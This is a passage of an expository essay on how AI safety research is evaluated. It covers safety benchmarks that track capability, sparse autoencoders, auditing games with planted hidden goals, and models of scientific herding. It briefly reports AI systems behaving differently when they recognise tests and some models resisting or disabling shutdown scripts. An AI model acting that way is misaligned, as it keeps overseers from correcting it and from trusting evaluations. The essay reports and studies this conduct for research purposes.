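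Outside testers at Apollo Research also could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested (Fortune, 2025). For the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic did not publish full results from its scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model often recognised them. The company said it did not trust the results to represent real behaviour (quoted by Willison). In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, though the effects on its behaviour so far seemed modest.

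Statistics can catch some models that behave differently when tested. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used the answers of many models to estimate how difficult each test question was. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones then looks suspicious. When the team instructed models to be especially cautious on only some of the questions, this check caught at least 80% of those models but also flagged 10% of ordinary ones. It would not have helped with Sonnet 4.5's perfect score, because a model that passes every question doesn't show this pattern.

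### What existing safety benchmarks measure

Researchers have built dozens of safety benchmarks, but few people have checked what they measure. In *Safetywashing* (July 2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined how much models' scores on these benchmarks improve just because the models are more capable. Hendrycks, the critic of "genius worship" in interpretability, co-wrote the paper.

Researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Principal component analysis combined each model's twelve scores into a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. The researchers then checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the capability score. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means the reverse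 order. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
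| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so the first four benchmarks in the table tracked capability at least as closely as those tests do. Ren's team found that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A developer could raise its scores on these by training a bigger model and present the gain as progress on safety, which the team called safetywashing.

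A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If one model answers half of its yes-or-no questions correctly and always assigns 50% confidence, while another answers 90% correctly and always assigns 90% confidence, both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a popular measure, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, and lower is better. The first model scores 0.25, and the second scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The second model looks better calibrated only because it answers more questions correctly. Across language models, good Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration.

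A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since more capable models may repeat fewer misconceptions. But a higher score is then weak evidence that an alignment method helped. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing methods on the same model, but Ren and colleagues argue that such rules have tended to erode as other people adopt a benchmark. They also suggest that work by famous safety researchers often counts as safety research by default, and that companies and grant applicants have reasons to encourage the confusion. These explanations are plausible, but the correlations don't test them.

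Some of the paper's conclusions go further than its data. It approves of WMDP because bigger models score worse on it, but WMDP is a knowledge test with the scoring reversed, so its −87.5% correlation with capability is as strong as one of 87.5%. The paper also concludes that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research, but a bad benchmark for a danger doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

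The models in that study are now old, but newer work has found similar problems. Ren's team had criticised Google DeepMind for reporting one part of BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety measure, because scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Two years later, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, and it was still often the only bias result companies published with a new model. Benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked models quite differently. Some of them may be invalid, or a word like "bias" may cover several different things.

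Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single "safety" score would account for only 47% of the differences between models on eight benchmarks. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). A training method that made a model refuse more requests of every kind would therefore look like progress on the two refusal tests.

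An even cruder strategy, answering "unsafe" every time, works on R-Judge, which asks models to label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated this strategy's F1, the usual score, which combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct (52.7% here) with the share of unsafe records that are caught (100%). The result, 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69, was higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested. They also saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and another safety benchmark, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models, which shows that audits of benchmarks can also mislead when they use only a few models.

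### Whether a young field should have benchmarks

In an essay on qualitative research, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argued that interpretability researchers are still working out their field's goals, so they should be free to explore without benchmarks, fixed metrics or settled rules about what counts as a result. The history of SAE research doesn't clearly support or undermine this view. SAE researchers did have metrics, and DeepMind's team thinks chasing them wasted months.

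Potts sympathises with Olah and Jermyn but argues that, without benchmarks, popular groups get attention whatever they do, while everyone else has to justify every assumption. If a field has benchmarks, an unknown group with a strange idea can point to its score. He began his career in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program is still called a program more than thirty years after the book of that name. Potts accepts that benchmarks can also trap people into refining old ideas, but they needn't be permanent. His group built AxBench in a few months on a small budget, and he thinks Anthropic could afford a new benchmark every week.

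AxBench is a fair test of Potts's argument, and the result was mixed. DeepMind's team took this outside group's benchmark into account when it moved away from SAEs two months later. Yet by Potts's own account, most negative results had little effect until influential insiders agreed with them, so a benchmark showing that a popular method is outperformed may not be enough to make researchers care.

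Nanda's team proposes proxy tasks, which stand in for goals that nobody can test yet. A proxy is good if success on it would make researchers more confident that they were getting closer to the real goal. Reconstruction error fails this test because the team couldn't name a goal that it tracked. A proxy doesn't have to be a leaderboard, and a single prediction can be enough. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. They predicted that clearer instructions would fix the problem, and the model then always complied. (Some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted in a similar test by another group, so the explanation may not hold for every model.)

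The team warns that proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. It recommends continually looking for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge, and replacing the proxy when they do. It also advises researchers to explore freely for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, before checking whether they have found anything that holds up. This is sensible advice for one team, but it doesn't solve Potts's problem, because if each group chooses its own proxies and drops them when they stop being useful, an outsider has no shared test on which to compete.

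Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, objected to the emphasis on practical payoff within ten years. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and he thinks that asking researchers to do so steers them away from important discoveries. He thinks much of the field works on small improvements that could never add up to a solution, and he described pragmatic interpretability as another step in that direction, though more principled than most. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that people who pursue them may sincerely expect to reduce the risk substantially. DeepMind's team conceded that open-ended research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should do it, but expects too many researchers to choose it because they enjoy it.

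The two sides disagree mainly about what alignment requires. If many partial safeguards would be enough, proxy tasks favor the right work. If alignment requires a theory of intelligence that nobody has yet, researchers who rely on proxy tasks might reject early versions of that theory because a well-written prompt scores higher. The disappointing results for SAEs don't settle the disagreement, since a method that fails after a few years could still succeed after forty. But Ngo's argument would justify almost any unproductive research, so it needs some way to tell a slow discovery from a dead end.

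### Auditing games

Auditing games are meant to test how well researchers understand a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers, who had not been told the goal, tried to discover it. Because the goal was planted, the game has a known right answer, which ordinary interpretability research lacks. The investigators can also use any method, so a complex technique is judged against simply talking to the model.

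Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped investigators extract a hidden goal that had been planted in a model as part of an auditing game. DeepMind's team, which had given up on SAEs for most purposes, says it would still welcome SAE research built around such games. However, the investigators also had a dataset that included some of the documents used to plant the goal. These documents were obviously suspicious, and some of the winning approaches amounted to a clever search for them. The team doubts that this would work on a real hidden goal, which might not come from any such documents.

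Anthropic's 2026 test of natural language autoencoders (NLAs) used the same kind of game, with AI agents acting as the investigators. Researchers can therefore repeat the game many times and compare tools by their success rates. The NLA helped only when the agents could not search the data that contained the planted documents. In both games, the results depended heavily on what the investigators could see, so a tool that helps in one set-up may not help in another.

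A planted goal may also be easier to find than one that develops by accident during training, but nobody can measure the difference without an example of an accidental one. Investigators who know that something is hidden can keep looking until they find it, whereas a real audit must sometimes conclude that there is nothing to find. To test that, the games need models with no planted goal, so that a tool that reports something suspicious in every model would lose points for false alarms.

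## Formal models of how researchers converge on an untested method

The history of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shows that researchers can gather around a method before anyone has compared it with simpler ones. It doesn't show why, because careful and careless researchers could have left the same record. In a formal model, researchers follow a few simple rules, and the modeller works out what the group would do. In several such models, the group makes a poor choice even though everyone in it is honest and reasons well. Economists and philosophers built these models to explain things like medical fads and disputes in chemistry, so how well each applies to alignment research is a matter of judgement.

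### When copying is reasonable

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Suppose alignment researchers are deciding in turn whether to adopt a new method, which is equally likely to be good or useless. Each researcher runs one private test, which gives the right answer with probability $p$. Each also sees what all the earlier researchers chose, but not their test results. Anyone who finds the two options equally attractive flips a coin.

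Let $p$ be 0.7. Ana goes first and has only her own test, so she adopts the method if the result is favourable. Ben goes second and can work out Ana's result from her choice. If she adopted the method, he adopts it too when his test is favourable, and flips a coin when it is unfavourable because the two results cancel out.

Suppose Chloe goes third, after Ana and Ben have both adopted the method, and her own test is unfavourable. Two adoptions in a row happen with probability 0.595 if the method is good and 0.195 if it is useless, so before she looks at her own test, the chance that it is good is 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or 75%. Her test lowers that to 57%, which is still more than half, so she adopts. She would have adopted whatever her test result, so everyone after her learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. This starts an information cascade, in which everyone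 adopts regardless of their own test unless outside news arrives.

The 0.595 is the probability that the first two researchers start a correct cascade when the method is good:

$$p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p) = \frac{p(1+p)}{2} = 0.595$$

The first term covers two favourable tests, and the second covers a favourable test for Ana and a coin flip that makes Ben adopt. By the same reasoning, they start a wrong cascade with probability

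$$\frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2} = 0.195$$

In the remaining 21% of cases, one researcher adopts the method and the other rejects it. Their choices cancel out, and the next pair starts afresh. So about 25% of sequences (0.195/(0.195 + 0.595)) end with everyone making the wrong choice. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten researchers is 0.21⁵, or 0.04%.

Copying is sensible for each researcher, since one who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, but it is very wasteful for the group. If 15 researchers tested the method independently and took a majority vote, they would be wrong about 5% of the time. Even three researchers voting this way would be wrong only 22% of the time, making them more reliable than a cascade of a thousand.

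A slightly better-informed leader can make a field wrong more often. Suppose Ana's test is right 71% of the time, everyone else's is right 70% of the time, and everybody knows this. Ben follows Ana even against his own test, and so does everyone after him, so the whole field is wrong 29% of the time. If Ana's test were right only 69% of the time, Ben would trust his own, later researchers would learn something from his choice, and the field's error rate would fall to about 20%. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect the adoption of scientific theories to depend on the reputation of their first supporters, since even physicists can't check the evidence for every major theory. Anthropic's early work on SAEs could have had this kind of influence if others thought Anthropic's researchers were even a little better placed to judge.

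### Why a cascade can reverse overnight

A cascade reflects only the evidence of its first few members, however many people join later. After ten thousand adoptions, a rational observer should still put the chance that the method is good at 75%, so a modest amount of new evidence can end the cascade.

Suppose a trusted team publishes an unfavourable test. If such tests are right more than about 57% of the time, researchers whose own results were unfavourable stop copying others and act on their own results. If the tests are right more than about 88% of the time, even researchers with favourable results give up the method, and the field reverses at once. For example, if the public test is right 90% of the time, a researcher with a favourable private result who was 88% confident in the method drops to 44%.

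A weaker public result works more slowly. If everyone has adopted a useless method, an unfavourable public test that is no more accurate than anyone's private one leads researchers to use their own evidence again, and the field ends up rejecting the method 62% of the time. When such a test is mistaken, it overturns a correct cascade only 11% of the time. Publishing even weak evidence once a cascade is under way therefore helps on balance. With $p$ at 0.75, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the chance of being in the correct cascade after 1,000 people rises from 81% with no public results to 86% with an average of one, and to 98% with ten.

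A noisy announcement made before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because it influences the first few choices and so makes them less informative to everyone else. An early laboratory announcement could have this effect even if it were entirely accurate.

Sudden reversals help to distinguish cascades from other kinds of conformity. If people punish dissenters, enjoy conforming, or benefit from using the same tools as their colleagues, a consensus gets harder to shift as more people join it, whereas a cascade doesn't get harder to shift as it grows. A second sign of a cascade is variation between places that a practice's merits can't explain. Surgeons routinely removed children's tonsils for decades without support from controlled studies, and in the late 1960s and 1970s they did so six times as often in New England as in Sweden. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that doctors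 were copying their neighbours, though they accept that real cases usually mix several causes.

As Potts remembers it, opinion turned against SAEs quickly after Google DeepMind's team published its negative results in March 2025. A cascade would produce that pattern, but the results were also strong enough evidence to change the minds of people who had properly weighed all the earlier evidence.

The speed of the turn away from SAEs counts against a cruder kind of herding, which Eyster and Rabin study in *Rational and Naive Herding*. In their model, people assume that each earlier choice reflects only the chooser's private information. Someone who reasons this way treats ten adopters as ten favourable tests and becomes 99.98% sure that the method works, when she should be 75% sure. An unfavourable result from a public test that is right 90% of the time would lower her confidence only to 99.8%.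 If most SAE researchers had reasoned this way, DeepMind's announcement should have had much less effect.

The model's most important assumption is that people see each other's choices but not each other's evidence. If they could also see each other's test results, the evidence would accumulate, and a long enough run of unfavourable results would end any cascade. The assumption fits alignment specialists badly, because they publish much of their evidence, often with code. Templeton's team at Anthropic cited unfavourable findings about SAEs in the same paper that made SAEs famous. DeepMind's team tested Anthropic's technical suggestions and rejected some of them, which people in a cascade would have had no reason to do.

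The cascade model fits newcomers better. A student who picks a topic by looking at what the well-known groups work on can see their choices but not the failed experiments that nobody wrote up. In a version of the model where testing takes resources, people stop testing once a cascade has begun. This resembles the long period when few people compared SAEs with linear probes, although that gap could also have arisen because researchers never thought of the comparison.

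### When everyone shares results

Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found that sharing all evidence can lead a community astray, even though it solves the problem of hidden evidence. In his model everyone reports their results honestly, yet a group can be more reliable when its members know less about what the others have found.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with a story about doctors. The doctors know that an old drug works for 50% of patients. A new drug works for 50.1%, but they aren't sure whether its rate is 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better. In every round, she gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she thinks is better, then updates her belief using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.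 A doctor learns nothing from prescribing the old drug, because she already knows how well it works. If all the doctors go back to the old drug, they get no more evidence about the new one and never find out that it is better.

The new drug should work for 501 patients in 1,000 on average, but its advantage over the old one is so small that about 46% of batches fall below 500 by chance. Suppose it works for only 480 of one doctor's patients. About one batch in ten does this badly or worse. A colleague who was 53% confident in the new drug drops to 49% after seeing this result and goes back to the old one. If only two colleagues hear about the batch, others will continue to test the drug and can later correct the mistake. If everyone hears about it, and no better results arrive at the same time, all the doctors who only slightly favoured the new drug stop testing it together.

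Zollman simulated groups of three to ten people in different networks. In a cycle, each person hears from two neighbours, and in a complete network everyone hears from everyone. Groups in the complete network agreed faster, but groups in the cycle were more likely to agree on the better option.

Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with many other settings, at least 10,000 times for each. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients per round, the cycle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new drug worked for 51% of patients. It disappeared at 52.5% or more, because at 52.5% the drug works for fewer than 500 patients in only about one batch in twenty. Larger groups also gained less from the cycle. With 100 doctors and the original tiny difference between the drugs, doctors in the complete network reached the right answer 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds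 on average. Doctors in the cycle always reached it, but took 1,977 rounds.

Restricting communication helps only when there are few researchers, each round produces little data, and the options are almost equally good. Otherwise it only slows everyone down. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in simulations of this kind, but other researchers did when they changed the assumptions. They found that communication helps when people regularly try the option they think is worse, and when some participants are biased and trying to persuade the rest. Rosenstock and colleagues think the match between such models and real science is "loose at best". Zollman's later paper *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* (2012) concludes that more contact can promote both agreement and truth, though not always.

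Alignment research meets some of the conditions for the Zollman effect. The community is small, its members read the same forums, and decisive results are rare. But the important differences between methods were large. Almost any honest comparison would have detected the gap between prompting and SAE features in AxBench, and it wouldn't have mattered how many people heard about it. The effect is more likely where methods are close, such as successive SAE designs that standard benchmarks can barely distinguish.

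The model also predicts that the lasting mistake is abandoning a good option too early, which is not the mistake critics of SAEs complain about. Doctors who wrongly favour a new drug keep prescribing it, and so keep collecting the evidence that will change their minds. If the model applies to SAEs at all, it applies to the period after March 2025, when a few bad results may have discouraged work that could still have improved the method.

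The network model corrects itself only if using a method shows whether it works, an assumption that alignment research often violates. A doctor who prescribes a drug finds out whether patients recover, but a researcher who trained sparse autoencoders in early 2024 mostly found out how well they reconstructed activations. Hundreds of people could use the method for a year without producing much evidence on whether it was useful, and no change in who shared results with whom would have made up for that.

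### Selection for productive but unreliable work

The doctors in Zollman's model want only to find the better drug, and none of them has a career to think about. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulate 100 laboratories that compete to survive. One in ten of the new hypotheses they test is true. Each laboratory has a level of effort $e$, between 1 and 100, and a power $W$, the chance that it detects a true effect. The chance that it starts a study in any given time step, and the rate at which it mistakes false hypotheses for true ones, are

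$$h = 1 - 0.2\log_{10} e, \qquad \alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1-W)\,e}$$

More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. With $W$ at 0.8, the consequences for a laboratory that tests only new hypotheses are as follows:

| Effort | Studies per 100 steps | Positive results per 100 steps | Share of positive results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 20 | 69% |
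| 1 | 100 | 68 | 88% |

Journals in the model publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones, so the most careless laboratory in the table publishes more than eight times as much as the most careful one. When a laboratory closes, a new one replaces it and copies the methods of an existing laboratory, with small random changes. Laboratories with more publications are more likely to be copied. Over many generations, average effort falls close to the minimum, and most published findings are false. This happens without anyone cheating or even responding to the incentives, because fewer new laboratories inherit careful methods.

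In Smaldino and McElreath's model, replication slowed the fall in laboratories' effort, but effort still reached its minimum even when half of all studies were replications. This happened under generous conditions, in which journals published every replication, each was worth half as much as a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. In a separate, simpler simulation with enough replication, careful laboratories did better on average, but the very best performers were careless ones that had escaped a failed replication by luck. Effort still fell because those few had most of the descendants.

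Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this showed no sign of improving over the period, although methodologists had complained about it since 1962. We would expect this from the model. Smaldino and McElreath describe such evidence as persuasive but not conclusive, and they did not test the model across its full range of settings. They believe its conclusion holds if negative results are harder to publish or if careless work is quicker.

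Careless interpretability work is certainly quicker. Kantamneni's group saw the advantage of SAEs disappear each time it looked hard for a strong baseline. A group that stopped looking sooner would have had a positive result to publish and more time for the next project. It is less clear whether negative results are harder to publish, since several of the best-known papers on SAEs in 2025 were negative. But some of these came from a large laboratory, and a student with the same results might have found it harder to get attention.

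The most important assumption is that careers depend on the volume of output and that successful researchers pass on their habits. This is doubtful for alignment so far. Many people in the field arrived recently, so selection has had few generations to work, whereas the simulations ran for a million time steps. Smaldino and McElreath point out that copying the habits of successful groups would speed the process up. But a researcher who copies a famous interpretability team may also pick up its habit of publishing its own failures.

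If selection were at work, baselines would get weaker and failed re-tests would become more common as the field grew. Navaie found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent check of its central claim, but a single snapshot can't show a trend. The model can also explain why weak claims for a popular method survive, but not how the method became popular, which is the main thing that needs explaining. Its laboratories pick new hypotheses independently and show no tendency to crowd around one of them.

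### How competition for credit can spread people out

Incentives can also discourage convergence. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asks how a community should distribute its members among rival approaches, and whether they would choose that distribution voluntarily. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had what looked like proof that continents could not move, but a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Even if the evidence made it unreasonable to believe the theory, geology benefited from having someone work on it.

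Kitcher illustrates the problem with chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. X-ray images are more promising than guessing with toy models, so every chemist sensibly chooses X-rays, and they never find the answer. In one version of his model, $n$ people working on a method whose long-run chance of success is $p_i$ succeed with probability $p_i(1 - e^{-kn})$. This rises quickly at first and then levels off, and a larger $k$ means that a method needs fewer people. If at most one of two methods can work and $N$ people are available, the best number to put on the more promising one is

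$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

Suppose the better method has a long-run chance of success of 0.5, the other has 0.25, and $k$ is 0.05. With 100 researchers, the best split is 57 on the better method and 43 on the other, which gives a 69% chance that one of the methods succeeds. If all 100 choose the better method, the chance is only 50%. A group of 10, however, should all work on the better method, and splitting becomes worthwhile only once there are 15 researchers.

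In a very small field, it can be right for everyone to pursue the most promising idea. As the field grows, this becomes a mistake, even if nobody has learned anything new about the idea. Work on SAEs, a reasonable bet in 2023, could therefore have become an unreasonable one by the middle of 2024 just because so many people had joined.

The conclusion depends on diminishing returns. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. If one method needs the whole workforce to reach its full potential, splitting the group can keep both methods from succeeding. SAE research partly fit this description, because training a large collection of SAEs took more money and engineering than most groups had. After Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, which is such a collection, the need for those resources was no longer much of a reason for another academic group to join.

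Some researchers still have to choose the less promising method, and Strevens (2003) argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that the way scientists award credit gives them a reason to. Under the priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit, and everyone else gets little or none. A researcher therefore has to consider both how likely a method is to succeed and how likely she is to be the first to succeed with it. Her chance of being first falls as more researchers work on the method.

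In the example with 100 researchers, suppose that everyone working on a method is equally likely to be the first to succeed with it. Researchers will then move between the methods until nobody can gain by switching, which leaves 72 on the better method and 28 on the other. The chance of success is 67%, almost as good as the 69% that an all-knowing planner could achieve. Although these researchers care only about credit, they do much better than a community in which everyone works on whatever looks most promising.

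Alignment research fits this model poorly in one important respect. The priority rule works only if people can recognise a discovery. A chemist's proposed structure can be shown to be right or wrong, but nobody can yet confirm that a method would catch deception in a system much more capable than today's. Researchers therefore get credit for other things, such as readable features, a striking demonstration or a large number of citations. Researchers working on the same method don't divide this credit as they would a single prize. Work on a popular method has more readers, more people who might cite it and more employers who understand it, so a method's popularity may attract researchers instead of deterring them.

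The priority rule is also best suited to goals where a second success adds little, such as finding the structure of a molecule. But two independent ways of detecting deception would be much better than one, because each might catch what the other misses. Independent checks of other people's results are valuable too, and the rule gives researchers little reason to do them. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens himself looks at how the rule can fail to direct scientists to the right projects.

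If credit did spread alignment researchers across methods, some would leave a crowded method for a neglected one before the crowded one failed. The evidence is mixed. Potts's group worked on an alternative to SAEs while SAEs were at their most popular. But he also kept meeting junior researchers who couldn't imagine working on anything but SAEs, even though they had the most to gain from a topic with less competition.

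### One history, several explanations

A model can fit the facts even if its mechanism didn't produce them. The rush into SAE research fits an information cascade, but to some extent it also fits Kitcher's model, in which a small community is right to concentrate on its best idea. The sudden loss of interest in 2025 could have been a cascade breaking, a good option abandoned too soon, as in Zollman's model, or a sensible response to a strong test. The publication record would look much the same in all three cases.

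Old notebooks and abandoned code, which researchers rarely publish, could provide better evidence. In a cascade, many people would have had discouraging results of their own in 2024 and carried on because everyone else did. If the early enthusiasm was a sensible bet, the records should contain few such results, or show people changing direction soon after getting them.

The models imply different remedies, so it matters which explanation is right. If the cause is a cascade, the remedy is for researchers to publish their tests, including weak and disappointing ones. But in the narrow conditions where the Zollman effect appears, spreading early results more widely could make a wrong decision more likely. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid this conflict: some researchers can keep testing the option that looks worse, or researchers can require more data before they settle a question.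 Either would also help to prevent a cascade. But if Smaldino and McElreath are right about careers, neither would last unless institutions changed how they hire, because the people who did the extra testing would publish less and train fewer successors.

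## Experiments and citation records on publicity, prestige and belief

The publication record mixes the effects of merit and fame. Experiments can separate them by keeping the work the same and changing only its apparent popularity, its author's name or its press coverage. The best experiments of this kind used pop songs, a finance paper and medical articles, so applying their results to alignment research takes some care.

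### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

Nobody can rerun history to see whether a hit song would become a hit again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) approximated this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running eight separate copies of a music market. Visitors to their website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The two experiments had 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers.

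The website assigned visitors to groups at random. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight groups, called "worlds", also saw how many times earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

If only merit mattered, the eight worlds should have ended with similar charts. To measure how far they differed, the team took each song's share of all downloads and averaged the gaps between every pair of worlds:

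$$u_i = \frac{1}{\binom{W}{2}}\sum_{j<k}\left|m_{ij}-m_{ik}\right|$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is song $i$'s share of the downloads in world $j$, and $W$ is the number of worlds. A song with 2%, 5% and 11% of the downloads in three worlds has gaps of 3, 6 and 9 points, which average to 6. The average gap across all songs was larger between the worlds where participants saw download counts than between random halves of the group that saw no counts. Downloads were also spread less evenly among the songs in all eight worlds than in that group.

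Quality, defined as a song's popularity among people who saw no counts, still had some effect. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

In the second experiment, the website listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid, and inequality and unpredictability both increased. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to a stronger social signal, but the sorted list also put popular songs where people would see them first. Some visitors may have downloaded the top song because they reached it before getting bored, rather than because they trusted other people's taste. Forums that sort posts by votes could have the same effect on which alignment ideas people read.

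The experiment also explains why popularity looks deserved in hindsight. People within one world seem to agree about which songs are good, so anyone who saw only that world could easily believe that the most popular song was bound to win. Similarly, the dominance of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2024 is weak evidence that they were the best available method, because nobody can observe which methods would have become popular if the field had developed differently.

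Downloading a song takes seconds, but a researcher who adopts a method may spend months on it and has a strong reason to check it first. Researchers can also test a method, whereas no test can show that a popular song is bad. These differences may weaken social influence in research, but Salganik and colleagues expect it to be much stronger outside their experiment, where marketing and critics play a part and people can talk to each other. The result probably applies best to a student choosing a first topic, who can see what is popular and has no results of her own yet.

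### The same paper under a famous name

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how much an author's name affects reviewers' judgment of a paper. The experiment used a finance paper by two members of the team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith had won the 2002 Nobel memorial prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute, so differences in affiliation could not affect the reviews. The team kept the paper offline until the experiment was over so that reviewers couldn't look up who had written it.

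A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. Depending on the group, they saw Smith as the corresponding author, or Inoua, or no name. The cleanest comparison uses the groups whose invitation was anonymous, because the name could not have affected who agreed to review:

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
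|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Rejection rates for the two names differed by 43 percentage points. With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be from about 30 to 55 points, which is large even at the low end. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely than those who saw Inoua's to agree that the paper's conclusions followed from its data, although everyone saw the same data.

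Fame also affected who agreed to review the paper. Of the researchers who answered the invitation, 38.5% agreed when it named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Those who agreed despite seeing Inoua's name were milder reviewers, which offset part of his disadvantage, and the rest was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Smith's advantage did not disappear.

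It can be rational for a reviewer to give weight to a famous name. Suppose she believes that 70% of papers by prominent researchers are sound, compared with 35% of papers by unknown ones, and that her own reading of a paper is right 70% of the time. If her reading goes against the paper, she should put the chance that it is sound at 50% under the famous name and 19% under the unknown one. But other people who use her verdict already know about Smith's prize. They count his reputation twice when they treat her review as fresh evidence, because the prize partly shaped it.

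The experiment used one paper and one very famous author in one field, so it doesn't measure how much a merely well-known name would sway reviewers. Reviewers who can rerun a paper's experiments might also rely less on names than those who have to judge a theoretical argument.

### The same abstract from different universities

A larger experiment found almost no effect of prestige. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six fields, from astronomy to public health, to rate an abstract from their own discipline. Everyone in a field read the same text, but the listed authors appeared to work at a high-status American university, a lower-status American one or a lower-status one abroad.

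On a scale from 4 to 20 points, the team's estimates are consistent with a difference between the groups of at most about a quarter of a point in either direction. Two of 36 comparisons between the groups were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and one of those two favoured the less prestigious university. Prestige also had no clear effect on whether the scientists said they would open the full paper or accept the abstract for a selective conference, although those estimates were less precise.

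Both experiments are well designed, so their results probably differ because of what they varied. Huber's reviewers judged a full paper for a real journal and saw the name of an author whose earlier work many of them knew. Nielsen's scientists rated an abstract in an online survey where nothing depended on their answers, and were told only where the authors worked. Nielsen and colleagues point out that prestige might matter more when reviewers have something at stake. They also asked everyone to read the abstract carefully, so they could not detect whether scientists skip papers from obscure institutions.

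Evidence from computer science suggests an effect somewhere in between. Nielsen and colleagues describe an experiment at a prestigious conference in which each of 500 papers went to two reviewers who knew where it came from and two who did not. Reviewers who knew a paper's origin were more likely to accept papers from top universities. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 71 leading computer science conferences and 21,535 articles. Newcomers had fewer papers at conferences that showed reviewers the authors' names, even after adjusting for each conference's size, age and reputation. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because conferences that hide names may differ in other ways that attract newcomers.

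An announcement from a frontier laboratory falls between these cases. Most readers know little about the department behind a university's name, but an interpretability researcher who sees a paper from Anthropic usually knows the team and its earlier papers, much as the finance reviewers knew Smith's. Huber's result is therefore the better guide, though we can only guess how much better. Huber's result makes Hendrycks's complaint about hero worship somewhat more plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone took up SAEs because they admired Chris Olah.

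### Press coverage that nobody read

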